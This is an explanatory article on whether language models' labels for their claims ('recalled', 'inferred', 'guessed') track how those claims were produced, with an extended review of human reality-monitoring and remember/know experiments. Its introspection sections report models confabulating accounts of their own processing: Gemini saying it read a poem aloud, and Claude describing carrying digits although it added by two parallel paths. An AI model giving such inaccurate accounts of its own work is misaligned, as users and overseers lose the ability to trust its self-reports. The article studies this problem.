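# Do a language model's source labels (recalled, inferred, guessed) match how its claims were produced?

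## What a source label claims about an answer

A language model usually answers a factual question without any indication of where the answer came from. Users can instruct it to tag each claim as "recalled", "inferred" or "guessed". Such a tag is a source label, a statement by a person or a model of how a claim came about. People often label their own claims ("I remember reading that", "I'm only guessing"), and psychologists have long studied how well they do it. A language model may produce the word "recalled" simply because it fits the text so far, so it is less clear how informative its labels are.

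A model asked where the children's author Astrid Lindgren was born may answer "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" because it stored this fact during training and retrieved it. It may also have no information about Lindgren and infer the country from her name, which looks Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses these two possibilities to introduce a dataset that separates such cases. A third possibility is that the model uses neither the fact nor the name, and picks Sweden because a country is a likely way to end a sentence about a birthplace. Each case calls for a different source label, but a reader can't tell which label is correct from the answer alone, because the wording is the same in all three.

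### How a model writes a claim, and then a label for it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text such as words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model turns tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but each question produces a different set of numbers inside the layers, which researchers call activations.

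The model ends this pass with a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, with some randomness if the operator allows it, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces both "Sweden" and the full stop after it.

A model's context window is the text it can draw on while it does this. The window holds the user's question, any documents the user has supplied and, as Anthropic's *Context windows* specifies, the response itself as it grows. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for its flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An answer can also come from parametric knowledge, the information that training has stored in the weights. A model that answers the Lindgren question without a document has only parametric knowledge and the wording of the question to go on.

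Some models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, might include a line such as "Lindgren sounds like a Swedish name". A trace can help a reader, but the model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output. A step in the trace can therefore misdescribe how the model produced the answer, just as a label can.

A source label is generated text, like the claim it describes. If a model has just written "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" and its instructions call for a tag, it may write "recalled" because that is a likely next word. An ordinary language model has no log of how it produced the claim, whereas a database can log which record it opened, and a programmer can print that log next to the result. The label usually comes after the claim, so the claim is already in the context window when the model generates the label.

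This leaves two kinds of information that could shape the label. The first is the visible text. Lindgren is famous and the question is easy, and people who answer easy questions about famous authors tend to say they remember the answer. An outside reader could choose "recalled" for the same reasons. The second is the activations from just before and during the claim, which later steps of the computation can still use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports signs that some Claude models use such earlier activations when they judge whether they had meant to write a particular word. So a model could in principle use them for at least some judgements about its own output.

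The two routes also differ in difficulty. When a model judges whether it wrote a word itself, the answer may be in its context window, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the near-perfect scores in one such task to that. The context window holds no comparable record of the computation that produced the word.

### What the three words mean for a machine

The generating process is the computation that produced a claim. "Recalled", "inferred" and "guessed" roughly describe that process, but their everyday meanings come from human memory and thought, so they need some adjusting to fit a language model.

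A model has recalled an answer if it stored the particular fact during training and produced the answer by retrieving that fact. For Lindgren, the weights would have to link her to her birthplace. Saynova and colleagues call this exact fact recall. It does not require any trace of the occasion when the model learned the fact.

A model has inferred an answer if it worked it out from other information, without retrieving the fact itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example. Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located and examined the model's internals as it answered. The model first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then combined this with the separate fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer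 changed to Sacramento, which shows that the answer depended on the intermediate step. A model that had memorised the question together with its answer would also have printed "Austin", but the right label for its answer would be "recalled".

A model has guessed if none of its information about the subject favours its answer over others of the same type. Saynova and colleagues describe a model that names a city when asked for a person's birthplace because a city is the right type of answer, although it has no relevant information about the person. "Recalled", "inferred" and "guessed" all fail to describe an answer that the model copies from a document in its context window, so a labelling scheme for everyday use would need a fourth word.

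The three labels are hard to separate, partly because the model uses its weights in all three cases. The weights may store a link between Lindgren and Sweden, but they also store one between Swedish-looking names and Sweden. "Recalled" therefore has to mean more than "came from the weights", or it would cover nearly everything a model produces without a document in its context.

Claims based on a person's name are also hard to label. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes someone called Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name looks Korean. They call this "heuristics recall" (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). A person who reasoned this way could explain the steps (the name is Korean, so the person is probably from Korea), and "inferred" seems a fair label. But a model may go directly from the spelling to the country without a separate step, and someone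 who thinks inference needs steps could reasonably call that a guess.

Guesses can also follow patterns in the training text. In another of their examples, a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", regardless of who Adam Doe is, because London and the words "was born in" occur together so often in that text.

An answer can also combine recall and inference. A model might have stored the fact that Lindgren wrote in Swedish but nothing about her birth, and infer "Sweden" from her language. The Dallas answer is also a mixture, because it took an extra step to join two stored facts. Processes can run in parallel too. The same Anthropic researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one that approximates the sum and one that works out its last digit. Similarly, a stored fact and a Swedish-looking name could both contribute to the answer "Sweden", and a one-word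 label could at best name the stronger influence.

### True, well calibrated, rightly labelled

Suppose the model adds a percentage to its label and writes "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden (recalled, 90%)". We can then check three things: whether the claim is true, whether the model's confidence is calibrated, and whether the label names the process that produced the claim. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, so about nine in ten of the claims marked 90% should be right. Any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass, as some invented cases show.

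A source label can be right even when the claim is false. Suppose a novelist was born in Bergen, but a common error in the training text puts her birth in Oslo. The model retrieves "Oslo" and writes "recalled, 90%". The label is right because the model did retrieve a stored item. The percentage may be right too, if nine in ten such claims are true and this is one of the exceptions.

Confidence fails alone when a model retrieves birthplaces, labels them "recalled", and marks every one 60% although 95% of them are correct. Any true answer from this batch has the right label and a number that is much too low. (Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so the fault only shows once someone has counted.)

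A source label can be wrong even when the answer is true and its confidence is well calibrated. The model in the earlier example has no information about Lindgren and relies on her name. It correctly answers "Sweden" with 90% confidence, and its name-based answers are right 90% of the time. But it labels the answer "recalled", although it had no information about her to recall. Checking the answer against an encyclopedia or testing the percentages wouldn't reveal this mistake. Only someone who knows how the model produced the answer can see it.

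Scoring answers for correctness is not enough to validate their source labels. If claims marked "recalled" were correct more often than claims marked "guessed", that would be useful to know, but a model could produce the same pattern by writing "recalled" whenever it is confident and "guessed" whenever it is not. The labels would then indicate the model's confidence rather than how it produced each claim.

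### Tracking and confabulation

A label tracks the process that produced an answer if the label changes when the process changes but the question and answer stay the same. To test this on Lindgren, an experimenter would get a model to answer "Sweden" from the stored fact on one occasion and from the name on another, and check whether the label changes from "recalled" to "inferred". This same-answer comparison keeps the question fixed because the model could otherwise choose the label from the question alone. A model can learn from ordinary text that people remember facts about famous authors and guess about obscure ones, and it could use that pattern to produce plausible labels without using any information about its own processing.

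Tracking is close to what Lindsey calls grounding, which requires a model's description of an internal state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description can be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a model that labels every answer "recalled" will be right about the answers it did recall, but its labels don't depend on how it produced them.

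Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also require a causal link between the state and the report, but they allow the model to infer the state from its own output. They accept a case in which Google's Gemini uses the style of its output to judge how much randomness the operator has set. Lindsey excludes reports that a model could have inferred from what it had already written. For source labels, this disagreement matters most when there is a reasoning trace. If the trace mentions a Swedish-sounding name and the label is "inferred", the model may have based the label only on reading its trace, as any user could. Without a trace, and with the answer held fixed, a difference in the label must come from inside the model or from random variation in the choice of words.

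Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used this kind of control to study a related ability. They kept the prompt identical, altered the model's internal state at one of ten positions in the text or left it alone, and asked the model which position they had altered, if any. All three models they tested named the right position more often than chance. A report can therefore depend on an internal state even when the text gives no clue. But detecting an artificial disturbance is very different from telling recall from inference. The researchers also note that information can be present in a model's internal states without appearing in its answer, so a source label may not reflect the difference between recall and inference even if the two look quite different inside the model.

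Confabulation is a sincere or fluent account that is not based on the facts or process it describes. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They think the most likely explanation is that it was imitating writers' accounts of how they write, since its training text contains many of them. Similarly, when Claude was asked how it got 95 from 36 and 59 in the addition example, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, not the two parallel paths that the researchers had found.

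Both of those accounts were wrong, but a confabulated label can also be right by luck. A model might recall Lindgren's birthplace and then write "recalled" only because people talk that way about famous authors. Anthropic also uses "confabulate" for plausible but untrue answers, such as invented details about a person the model knows nothing about. Such answers are false claims about the world, whereas a confabulated source label is an unfounded claim about the model's own processing.

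### What depends on the label

Source labels matter in practice because people weigh claims by their source. Anthropic tells its users that they can better anticipate mistakes once they understand where a model's knowledge comes from. A reader who sees "inferred from the name" next to a birthplace knows how the claim could be wrong, since many people with Swedish names were born in Minnesota. If the model writes "recalled" instead, the reader may not check it.

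Models' statements about their own processing are also used as evidence in the debate over whether models have anything like a mind. Comșa and Shanahan note that consciousness researchers often treat people's reports of their experiences as the gold standard, even though such reports can be wrong. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) extends some of this trust to models. It cites a series of studies of model self-knowledge, concludes that models' self-reports are more than confabulation, and asks whether training distorts them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is far more sceptical, arguing that when a model writes that it is uncertain, it may only be repeating how people express uncertainty in similar passages.

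Both could be right about different reports. The first paper's list of abilities includes predicting which questions a model will get right, and a model could do that without being able to tell a recalled answer from an inferred one. Lindsey's results suggest that accuracy may vary even within a single reply. He planted concepts in models' activations, and under favourable settings the best models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In one successful trial, the model also described the concept as "overly intense", a detail Lindsey thinks it may have made up.

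## How people judge where a memory came from

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied source monitoring, which is how people judge where a memory, belief or statement came from, such as whether they read about a film or heard about it from a friend. Reality monitoring is the part that separates what people perceived from what they generated themselves, by thinking or imagining. People use it when they try to remember whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it.

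Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published their account of reality monitoring in 1981. Johnson later recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that she had been bothered by the question of what stops people from making up their past entirely if remembering is largely construction, as many psychologists had come to think. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a broader framework and applied it to eyewitness testimony, unintended plagiarism and beliefs people acquire from fiction.

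### Inferring the source from cues

The framework's main claim is that people infer a memory's source when they remember it, rather than reading it from a label stored with the memory. They base the inference on whatever comes to mind along with the memory. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, list the main cues: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

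Memories of perceived events contain more sensory and contextual detail on average, and memories of imagined events contain more traces of mental work. Johnson and Raye suggested that people judge a memory's source either by weighing these features or by comparing the memory with similar ones. Either method can fail, because the difference only holds on average. In a 1988 experiment by Johnson, Foley and Leach, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. Imagining the speaker's voice had given the memory the kind of detail that normally comes from hearing.

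Most of these judgements are quick and automatic, but people sometimes reason more deliberately. Finding a train ticket can make someone more confident that they took a trip. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* describes a person who remembers a flying pig and decides they must have imagined it, because pigs can't fly. An outsider who heard the memory described could reach the same conclusion, so this kind of source monitoring doesn't need information that only the rememberer has.

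Traces of mental work are different because they come from the process that produced the memory. Garrison and colleagues cite experiments in which people identified their own words and mental images more accurately when they had taken more mental work to produce. A person's source label can therefore be inferred and still track that process, as long as the process leaves evidence and the person uses it.

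People also rely on general beliefs about their own memory. Someone who assumes they'd always remember thinking of a word will attribute a word to somebody else if their memory of it includes no trace of effort. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect. The belief is often reasonable, but it causes mistakes when a word came to mind so easily that it left hardly any trace.

### A typical experiment, step by step

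An experimenter measuring reality monitoring has to know the true source of every item. Garrison and colleagues measured it in 45 native English speakers, using 288 familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". The experiment ran in eight blocks, each with a study phase and a test.

In the study phase, participants saw 24 word pairs on a screen or heard them through headphones. Some pairs were complete. In others, dots or a silence replaced the second word, and participants had to supply it. At a signal, they said the whole pair, aloud in some blocks and silently in others. Participants therefore said "bacon and eggs" whether they had read "bacon and eggs" or "bacon and ...", but they generated the word "eggs" only in the second case.

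The test followed immediately, whereas other experiments leave a longer delay, which gives people time to forget. Participants were given the first word of each studied pair, mixed with 12 unstudied words. For each one, they had up to four seconds to say whether they had perceived the accompanying word or imagined it, or whether the word was new. The "new" option lets researchers distinguish forgetting a word from remembering it but getting its source wrong. The unstudied words also show which source people choose when there was none.

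Participants identified sources less accurately when they had heard the pairs than when they had read them. The researchers had expected this, because a word said in one's head is more like a heard word than a printed one. Participants were also less accurate after speaking silently than after speaking aloud. Speaking aloud leaves traces of movement and sound, which seem to help people tell apart the words they generated and the words they only repeated. In every condition, participants showed what psychologists call an externalising bias, mistaking imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

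Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, used a similar task with 47 people and 216 word pairs. Either the participant or the researcher read each pair aloud, and the second word was shown either in full or as only its first letter. Participants were much better at judging who had spoken than at judging whether they had seen or imagined the second word. A person can therefore be better at one kind of source judgement than another, even for the same words.

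This second experiment also comes close to a same-answer comparison in people. The researchers rotated the pairs between conditions, so some participants read a word in full while others had to complete the same word. To do well, participants needed some evidence of what had happened with each word in the study phase, not just an idea of which words people usually imagine.

### Separating memory from guesses

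A correct answer in these experiments may be a lucky guess. A researcher can't tell this from a single answer, but can estimate how often it happens from the pattern across many answers. Batchelder and Riefer (1990) introduced a family of statistical models for this in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*. The models are called "multinomial" because each answer falls into one of several categories, here "perceived", "imagined" and "new". They treat each answer as the end of a branching path, with a probability at every fork.

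For a word that the participant did perceive, the forks are as follows:

- D is the probability that the participant detects the word as old.
- d is the probability that they also know its source, once they have detected it.
- a is the probability that they guess "perceived" if they detect the word but don't know its source.
- b is the probability that they guess "old" if they don't detect the word.
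- g is the probability that they then guess "perceived" as its source.

The probability of a correct answer is D × d + D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g. Suppose a participant detects 80% of the words, knows the source of half of those, and picks a source at random when they don't know it. They call an undetected word old 30% of the time, and again pick its source at random. Three paths then lead to a correct answer:

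| What happens | Calculation | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the word and knows the source | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Detects the word and guesses the right source | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Misses the word, guesses "old" and then the right source | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Total correct | | 0.63 |

The participant names the correct source for 63% of the old words, but remembers the source for only 40% and guesses it for the other 23%. They guess the wrong source for another 23% and call the remaining 14% new. Garrison and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the number of correct sources by the number of words correctly recognised as old. This participant would therefore score 0.63 / 0.86, or 73%, although they know the source of only half the words they detect.

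Guessing can also look like a memory bias. If the same participant guesses "perceived" 80% of the time when they don't know the source, their accuracy rises to about 77% for perceived words and falls to 49% for imagined ones, even though they remember both kinds equally well. An externalising bias in the raw scores could therefore come from weaker memory for imagined words, from a habit of guessing "perceived", or from both.

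Researchers use new words to estimate guessing. Participants have no memory of these words from the study phase, so in the simplest version of the model every "perceived" or "imagined" answer to a new word is a guess. *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding* explains that subtracting these guesses from the other scores doesn't properly separate memory from guessing, because the correction also depends on how many words people detect.

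The full model has seven probabilities to estimate if detection and source knowledge can differ between perceived and imagined words. But three kinds of word with three possible answers each give only six independent proportions. Researchers therefore have to set some of the probabilities equal, for example by assuming that people guess sources the same way whether or not they detected the word.

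The multinomial model assumes that a participant either detects a word or doesn't. Kinchla, in *Comments on Batchelder and Riefer's multinomial model for source monitoring*, argued that this assumption conflicts with a large body of data on recognition memory, and preferred models in which evidence varies by degree. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994), in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, replied that their model was a good enough approximation for measuring differences between sources. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared a revised multinomial model with one based on degrees of evidence in five experiments and found them equally valid as measuring tools, so choosing between them matters less than correcting for guesses.

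The model also assumes that people can't know the source of a word they don't detect. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* cites an experiment that found no source memory for unrecognised words, but cautions that the result may be due to how such experiments present words and sources together. In everyday life, people can remember having a drink at a restaurant without remembering which drink it was.

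People who fail a source test may also still have the source stored in memory. Standard tests show each item without its source, which gives people little help in retrieving it. In *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021) therefore developed a test that makes stored source information easier to retrieve.

### When people get the source wrong

A well-known way to produce false memories uses word lists named after the psychologists Deese, Roediger and McDermott. Every word on such a list relates to one missing word. *Oersted Lecture 2013* (2013), a lecture on how students think, describes a classroom version with 24 words. Some relate to "needle" ("thread", "pin", "haystack") and others to "sleep" ("bed", "tired", "snore"), but neither "needle" nor "sleep" is on the list. Students look at the list for a minute and then write down the words they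 remember. Typically, more than half of them write at least one of the two missing words and are sure they saw it. The related words probably brought it to mind, and the students mistook their own thought for something they had read.

*Reality monitoring and metacognitive judgments in a false-memory paradigm* tested people on word pairs from 36 of these lists. Participants read some pairs in full and supplied the second word of others, then judged where each second word had come from and how confident they were. According to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, which gave the same material to language models, the participants tended to mistake words they had supplied for words they had read. Their confidence was most informative for words they had read. For words they had supplied, they were as confident when they got the source wrong as when they got it right.

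One explanation is that related words come to mind too easily. A person who reads "bed" and immediately thinks of "sleep" does little mental work, so they later have little evidence that they thought of the word themselves. People may therefore be unable to label their inferences reliably, since an easy inference may leave no more trace than something they read.

Feedback about accuracy seems to help people identify imagined memories and judge their own performance on them. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) found this in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, which compared feedback about accuracy with feedback about speed. The result comes from a short conference abstract without figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

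Similar memories can also interfere with each other. Across three studies in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like something they had seen or was related to it in meaning. The more lookalikes they had seen, the more mistakes they made. For instance, someone who imagined a lollipop and saw a magnifying glass might later believe they had seen the lollipop too, because they mistake visual detail from the magnifying glass for a memory of the lollipop.

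False memories can extend to whole events. Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real?* describes an experiment in which researchers led about 52% of participants to believe that a made-up incident had happened to them. One of the researchers noted that true memories tend to contain more sensory detail and emotion, but people can add both by imagining an event vividly.

A person can remember a fact but forget where they learned it. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, call this source amnesia, which clinicians had noticed in patients with memory disorders. In their study, one of two experimenters read out invented facts about well-known and unknown people, and participants were later tested on both the facts and their source. Because the facts were invented, participants could hardly have learned them anywhere else. According to *Characterizing cognitive aging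 in humans with links to animal models*, older adults lose more of their memory for sources than for the items themselves.

A person who can't remember learning a fact (source amnesia) may still be right to label it "recalled", because they may be retrieving it rather than working it out. Exact fact recall in a language model is similar. To study whether people also remember encountering an item, psychologists often ask them whether they "remember" it or just "know" it.

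People also make the opposite mistake and take someone else's idea for their own, which is called cryptomnesia or unintended plagiarism. A songwriter may hear a tune while busy with something else, forget hearing it, and later "compose" it. Because they were distracted, they remember few details about where the tune came from, so it feels like a new idea when it comes back. The songwriter would sincerely label the tune as invented, although they recalled it.

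People can also misjudge how good their source memory is. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* describes a mistaken belief that we remember expected sources better than unexpected ones. For example, people think they will better remember where they saw a toothbrush if it was in a bathroom than if it was in a kitchen. Items paired with expected sources are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for better memory. They also hold the belief before the experiment starts, so their judgement of their own memory rests partly on a plausible theory of how memory works.

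### Does grammar that marks the source help?

An English speaker can say "Ali came" without indicating how they know. In Turkish, the speaker has to choose a verb ending. "Ali geldi" normally implies that the speaker saw him come, and "Ali gelmiş" that they heard about it or inferred it, perhaps from a coat in the hall. Linguists call such markers evidentials. They work much like source labels, and Turkish requires one in every statement about a past event, so one might expect people who grow up using them to keep better track of what they saw and what they inferred.

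In *Monitoring sources of event memories*, Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016) tested this with English and Turkish speakers. Participants saw only visual evidence of an event's aftermath and had to infer the event itself. Later, they often reported having seen events they had only inferred. They made this mistake more often when the evidence came close to showing the event directly. The framework would predict this, because the memory then contained more of the visual detail that people expect from perception.

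Although Turkish speakers mark the difference between seeing and inferring throughout their lives, they were no better at remembering it than English speakers and made the same pattern of mistakes. The mistakes persisted when the researchers asked participants to report the specific source of each memory, so they didn't arise simply because nobody had asked about sources.

The study doesn't show how well Turkish speakers choose the verb ending when they describe something that has just happened. They may well choose correctly, because the evidence is still fresh. But once the memory of an inference resembles the memory of a perception, having to label its source doesn't bring back the missing evidence.

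## Recollection, familiarity and the remember/know/guess test

A person may see someone in the street and recall standing behind them in a bookshop and noticing their funny hat. Psychologists call this recollection, which means retrieving something together with details of the occasion on which one encountered it. If the person only senses that they have seen this someone before, psychologists call it familiarity. In 1985, the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed studying the difference simply by asking people which of the two they had experienced.

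In a typical version of the test, participants study a list of words and later look for those words in a longer list. Next to each word they recognise, they write "R" for "remember" if they can consciously recollect seeing it in the study list, and "K" for "know" if they recognise it on some other basis. These letters are source labels. The researcher can check whether a word was on the study list, but can't directly check whether the letter matches how the participant recognised it.

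Tulving's first results suggested that people could use the labels sensibly. *Functional aspects of recollective experience* (Gardiner, 1988) reports that his participants gave fewer "remember" responses a week after studying the words, and fewer when they recalled words with cues than without. They also tended to be more confident about words they labelled "remember", a link that later became the basis of the main objection to the test.

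### Gardiner's instructions and experiments

John Gardiner turned the procedure into a standard method. He told participants to choose "remember" if they became "consciously aware again" of some part of the original experience, such as what the word looked like or what they were thinking at the time. "Know" meant recognising that the word was in the study booklet without recollecting anything about its appearance there. As an illustration, he noted that people usually just know their own name, but remember which film they last saw. People rarely doubt their own name, so a "know" response can be a confident one.

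In his first experiment, 32 students went through a list of 36 common words. Half of them wrote down a rhyme for each word, and the other half wrote down a word related in meaning. An hour later, they had to find the 36 words among 36 new ones. People usually remember words better after thinking about their meaning, and Gardiner wanted to know which label would reflect this. Haaf, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the remember–know task*, give the results as proportions:

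| Type of word | "Remember" | "Know" | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied for meaning | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Studied for rhyme | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| New | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Thinking about meaning nearly doubled the "remember" responses and left the "know" responses unchanged. In a second experiment, participants read some words and generated others from their opposites and a first letter. They recognised more of the generated words, and again the whole advantage was in the "remember" responses. After a week, participants gave "know" responses to new words about as often as to old ones, so the label no longer indicated any memory of the list.

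Gardiner concluded that "remember" and "know" don't simply stand for strong and weak memories. If they did, he argued, better study should have had some effect on the weak ones. He thought "know" might reflect a separate process, perhaps the one that makes people faster at reading a word they have recently seen, whether or not they recall seeing it.

### Why researchers added "guess"

Participants who can answer only "remember" or "know" must also use those labels for words they aren't sure about. In *Reporting Recollective Experiences*, Strack and Förster criticised the idea that the two labels reveal which memory system a person used. They argued that "know" mixes up knowing that something is the case with finding it familiar. They also found that "know" responses changed with participants' strategies for answering, such as how readily they said they had studied a word.

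When participants could also answer "guess", the strategies that Strack and Förster had studied affected only the guesses. According to Williams and Lindsay's *Different definitions of the nonrecollection-based response option(s)* (2019), Timo Mäntylä was the first to include a "guess" option, and Gardiner and colleagues then compared tests with and without it. If the instructions neither allowed nor forbade guessing, some participants wrote "know" when they were guessing. When they could write "guess", their "know" responses distinguished old words from new ones, but their guesses didn't.

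Gardiner and colleagues also asked participants to justify their labels. One participant explained a guess about the word "harp" by saying that the list had included quite a few musical instruments. This guess was really a sensible inference. They found similar reasoning behind other guesses, but none behind "know" responses.

Some answers that people mark "guess" in the remember/know/guess test would be labelled "inferred" in a language model. "Remember" and "know" both describe kinds of recall, so human results about them mostly concern a distinction within "recalled".

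Researchers also use these three labels for people's accounts of their own lives. In *Episodic Autobiographical Memory in Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, participants labelled a memory "remember" if they could relive perceptions, thoughts or feelings from the event, "know" if they simply knew what had happened, and "guess" for anything they had filled in by guessing. This task is closer than a recognition test to labelling claims in an answer, because participants produce the content themselves.

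The wording of the instructions also affects the labels. Some researchers define "know" as being certain without recollecting anything, others define it as a feeling of familiarity, and some replace the word "know" with "familiar". Williams and Lindsay randomly assigned 435 people to four sets of definitions, which differed only in the options between "remember" and "guess". Participants recognised the same share of words whichever definitions they received. But for words they had studied for meaning, they chose "remember" more often when the only middle option was "familiar" than when the middle options covered both familiarity and just knowing.

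This happened even though the definition of "remember" had not changed. Participants who had a fairly clear memory but no "know" option seem to have chosen "remember" because "familiar" sounded too weak. A label can therefore fail to track a memory, changing with the available options while the memory stays the same. The effect is modest, but it makes the raw number of "remember" responses a poor measure of how often people recollect.

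### Estimating familiarity from "know" responses

Participants are told to answer "know" only when they don't recollect encountering a word, so the share of "know" responses doesn't measure how often words feel familiar. If a word feels familiar and the participant also recollects encountering it, the answer is "remember" and the familiarity isn't counted.

Suppose recollection and familiarity are independent, so that a word is just as likely to feel familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Let R be the probability that a person recollects an old word and F the probability that it feels familiar. "Know" responses then come from words that are familiar but not recollected, so their probability is K = F(1 − R). Rearranging gives F = K/(1 − R).

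Other assumptions are possible. A person might only ever experience one of the two for a given word, or every recollected word might also feel familiar. These assumptions lead to very different readings of Gardiner's first experiment:

| Assumption | Familiarity | Studied for meaning | Studied for rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word is recollected or familiar, never both | K | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The two are independent | K/(1 − R) | 0.49 | 0.26 |
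| Every recollected word is also familiar | R + K | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Only the top row supports the conclusion that thinking about meaning leaves familiarity unchanged. If the two processes are independent, thinking about meaning nearly doubles familiarity. Subtracting the estimate for new words, about 0.07, wouldn't change this result much. We can't determine which row is right from the responses or from the participants themselves, because people don't report whether a word they recollected would have felt familiar anyway.

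### Process dissociation

Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, published in 1991, estimates recollection and familiarity without asking people for labels. It relies on the control that recollection gives people over their answers. People who recollect where they came across a word can accept or reject it as instructed, but people who only find the word familiar can't tell which to do.

Suppose participants read one list of words and hear another. They then take two kinds of test:

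- In the inclusion test, they should accept words from either list. They accept a word they read if they recollect it, or if they don't recollect it but it feels familiar. The probability is R + F(1 − R).
- In the exclusion test, they should accept only words they heard. If they recollect reading a word, they reject it. They wrongly accept it if it feels familiar and they don't recollect reading it. The probability is F(1 − R).

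Subtracting the acceptance rate in the exclusion test from the rate in the inclusion test gives R. If participants accept 70% of the read words in the inclusion test and 30% in the exclusion test, R is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The wrongly accepted 30% must come from the 60% of words that participants don't recollect, so F is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Someone with the same memory who labelled their answers would ideally write "remember" for 40% of the words and "know" for 30%. The formula K/(1 − R) would then also give 0.5 for familiarity. The two methods can check each other because one relies on people's reports and the other on their performance. *The Representational Consequences of Intentional Forgetting* cites evidence that the estimates agree if the instructions explain the two experiences carefully and ask people to be strict about "remember".

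Both calculations assume from the start that there are two processes, so agreement between the methods isn't independent proof of them. Both also assume that the processes are independent, and process dissociation further assumes that people recollect equally often in both tests. Process dissociation also counts only recollection that helps with the task. A participant who recalls sneezing when a word came up, but not whether they read or heard it, can't use this detail to reject the word. They would honestly write "remember", but the equations would count the word as familiar only.

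### The curves that two processes would produce

Andrew Yonelinas's dual-process signal detection model, developed in the 1990s, makes more detailed predictions. In this model, familiarity varies by degree. Old words feel more familiar than new ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so people must choose a cut-off above which they call a word old. Recollection either happens or doesn't, and new words never produce it. People therefore recognise an old word if they recollect it or if its familiarity is above the cut-off.

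To test the model, researchers ask participants how confident they are that each word is old. They first count only the most confident answers as "old", then include less and less confident ones. At each step, they plot the share of old words that participants accept (hits) against the share of new words they accept (false alarms). The resulting curve is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC).

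The table below shows what the model predicts if old words are on average one standard deviation more familiar than new ones, with and without recollection of 40% of the old words.

| False alarms | Hits from familiarity alone | Hits with recollection added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 46% |
| 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 30% | 68% | 81% |
| 50% | 84% | 90% |

Recollection makes the biggest difference when people are strict. When they make almost no false alarms, familiarity alone produces hardly any hits, but they still accept the 40% of words they recollect. The curve therefore starts well up the vertical axis and flattens towards the right. Familiarity alone would give a symmetrical curve that starts in the bottom left corner. If people relied only on recollection and otherwise guessed, the plot would be a straight line.

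Real recognition data usually give curved, lopsided plots, as the model predicts, but a lopsided curve doesn't require two processes. Some words on a list get more attention than others, so old words may vary more in strength than new ones, and this alone would make the curve lopsided.

If researchers convert both axes to standard scores, greater variation in strength gives a straight line, while Yonelinas's model gives a line that bends. But the bend is small, and Haaf and colleagues list the shape of the curves among the findings that both camps can explain.

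### One scale with two cut-offs

The main objection to the test is that people might have only one kind of evidence, the strength of a memory. They would then write "remember" if the strength is above a high cut-off, "know" if it is between that and a lower cut-off, and "new" if it is below both. Wayne Donaldson made this argument in 1996. In 2004, John Dunn showed that a model of this kind could fit a large collection of remember/know results.

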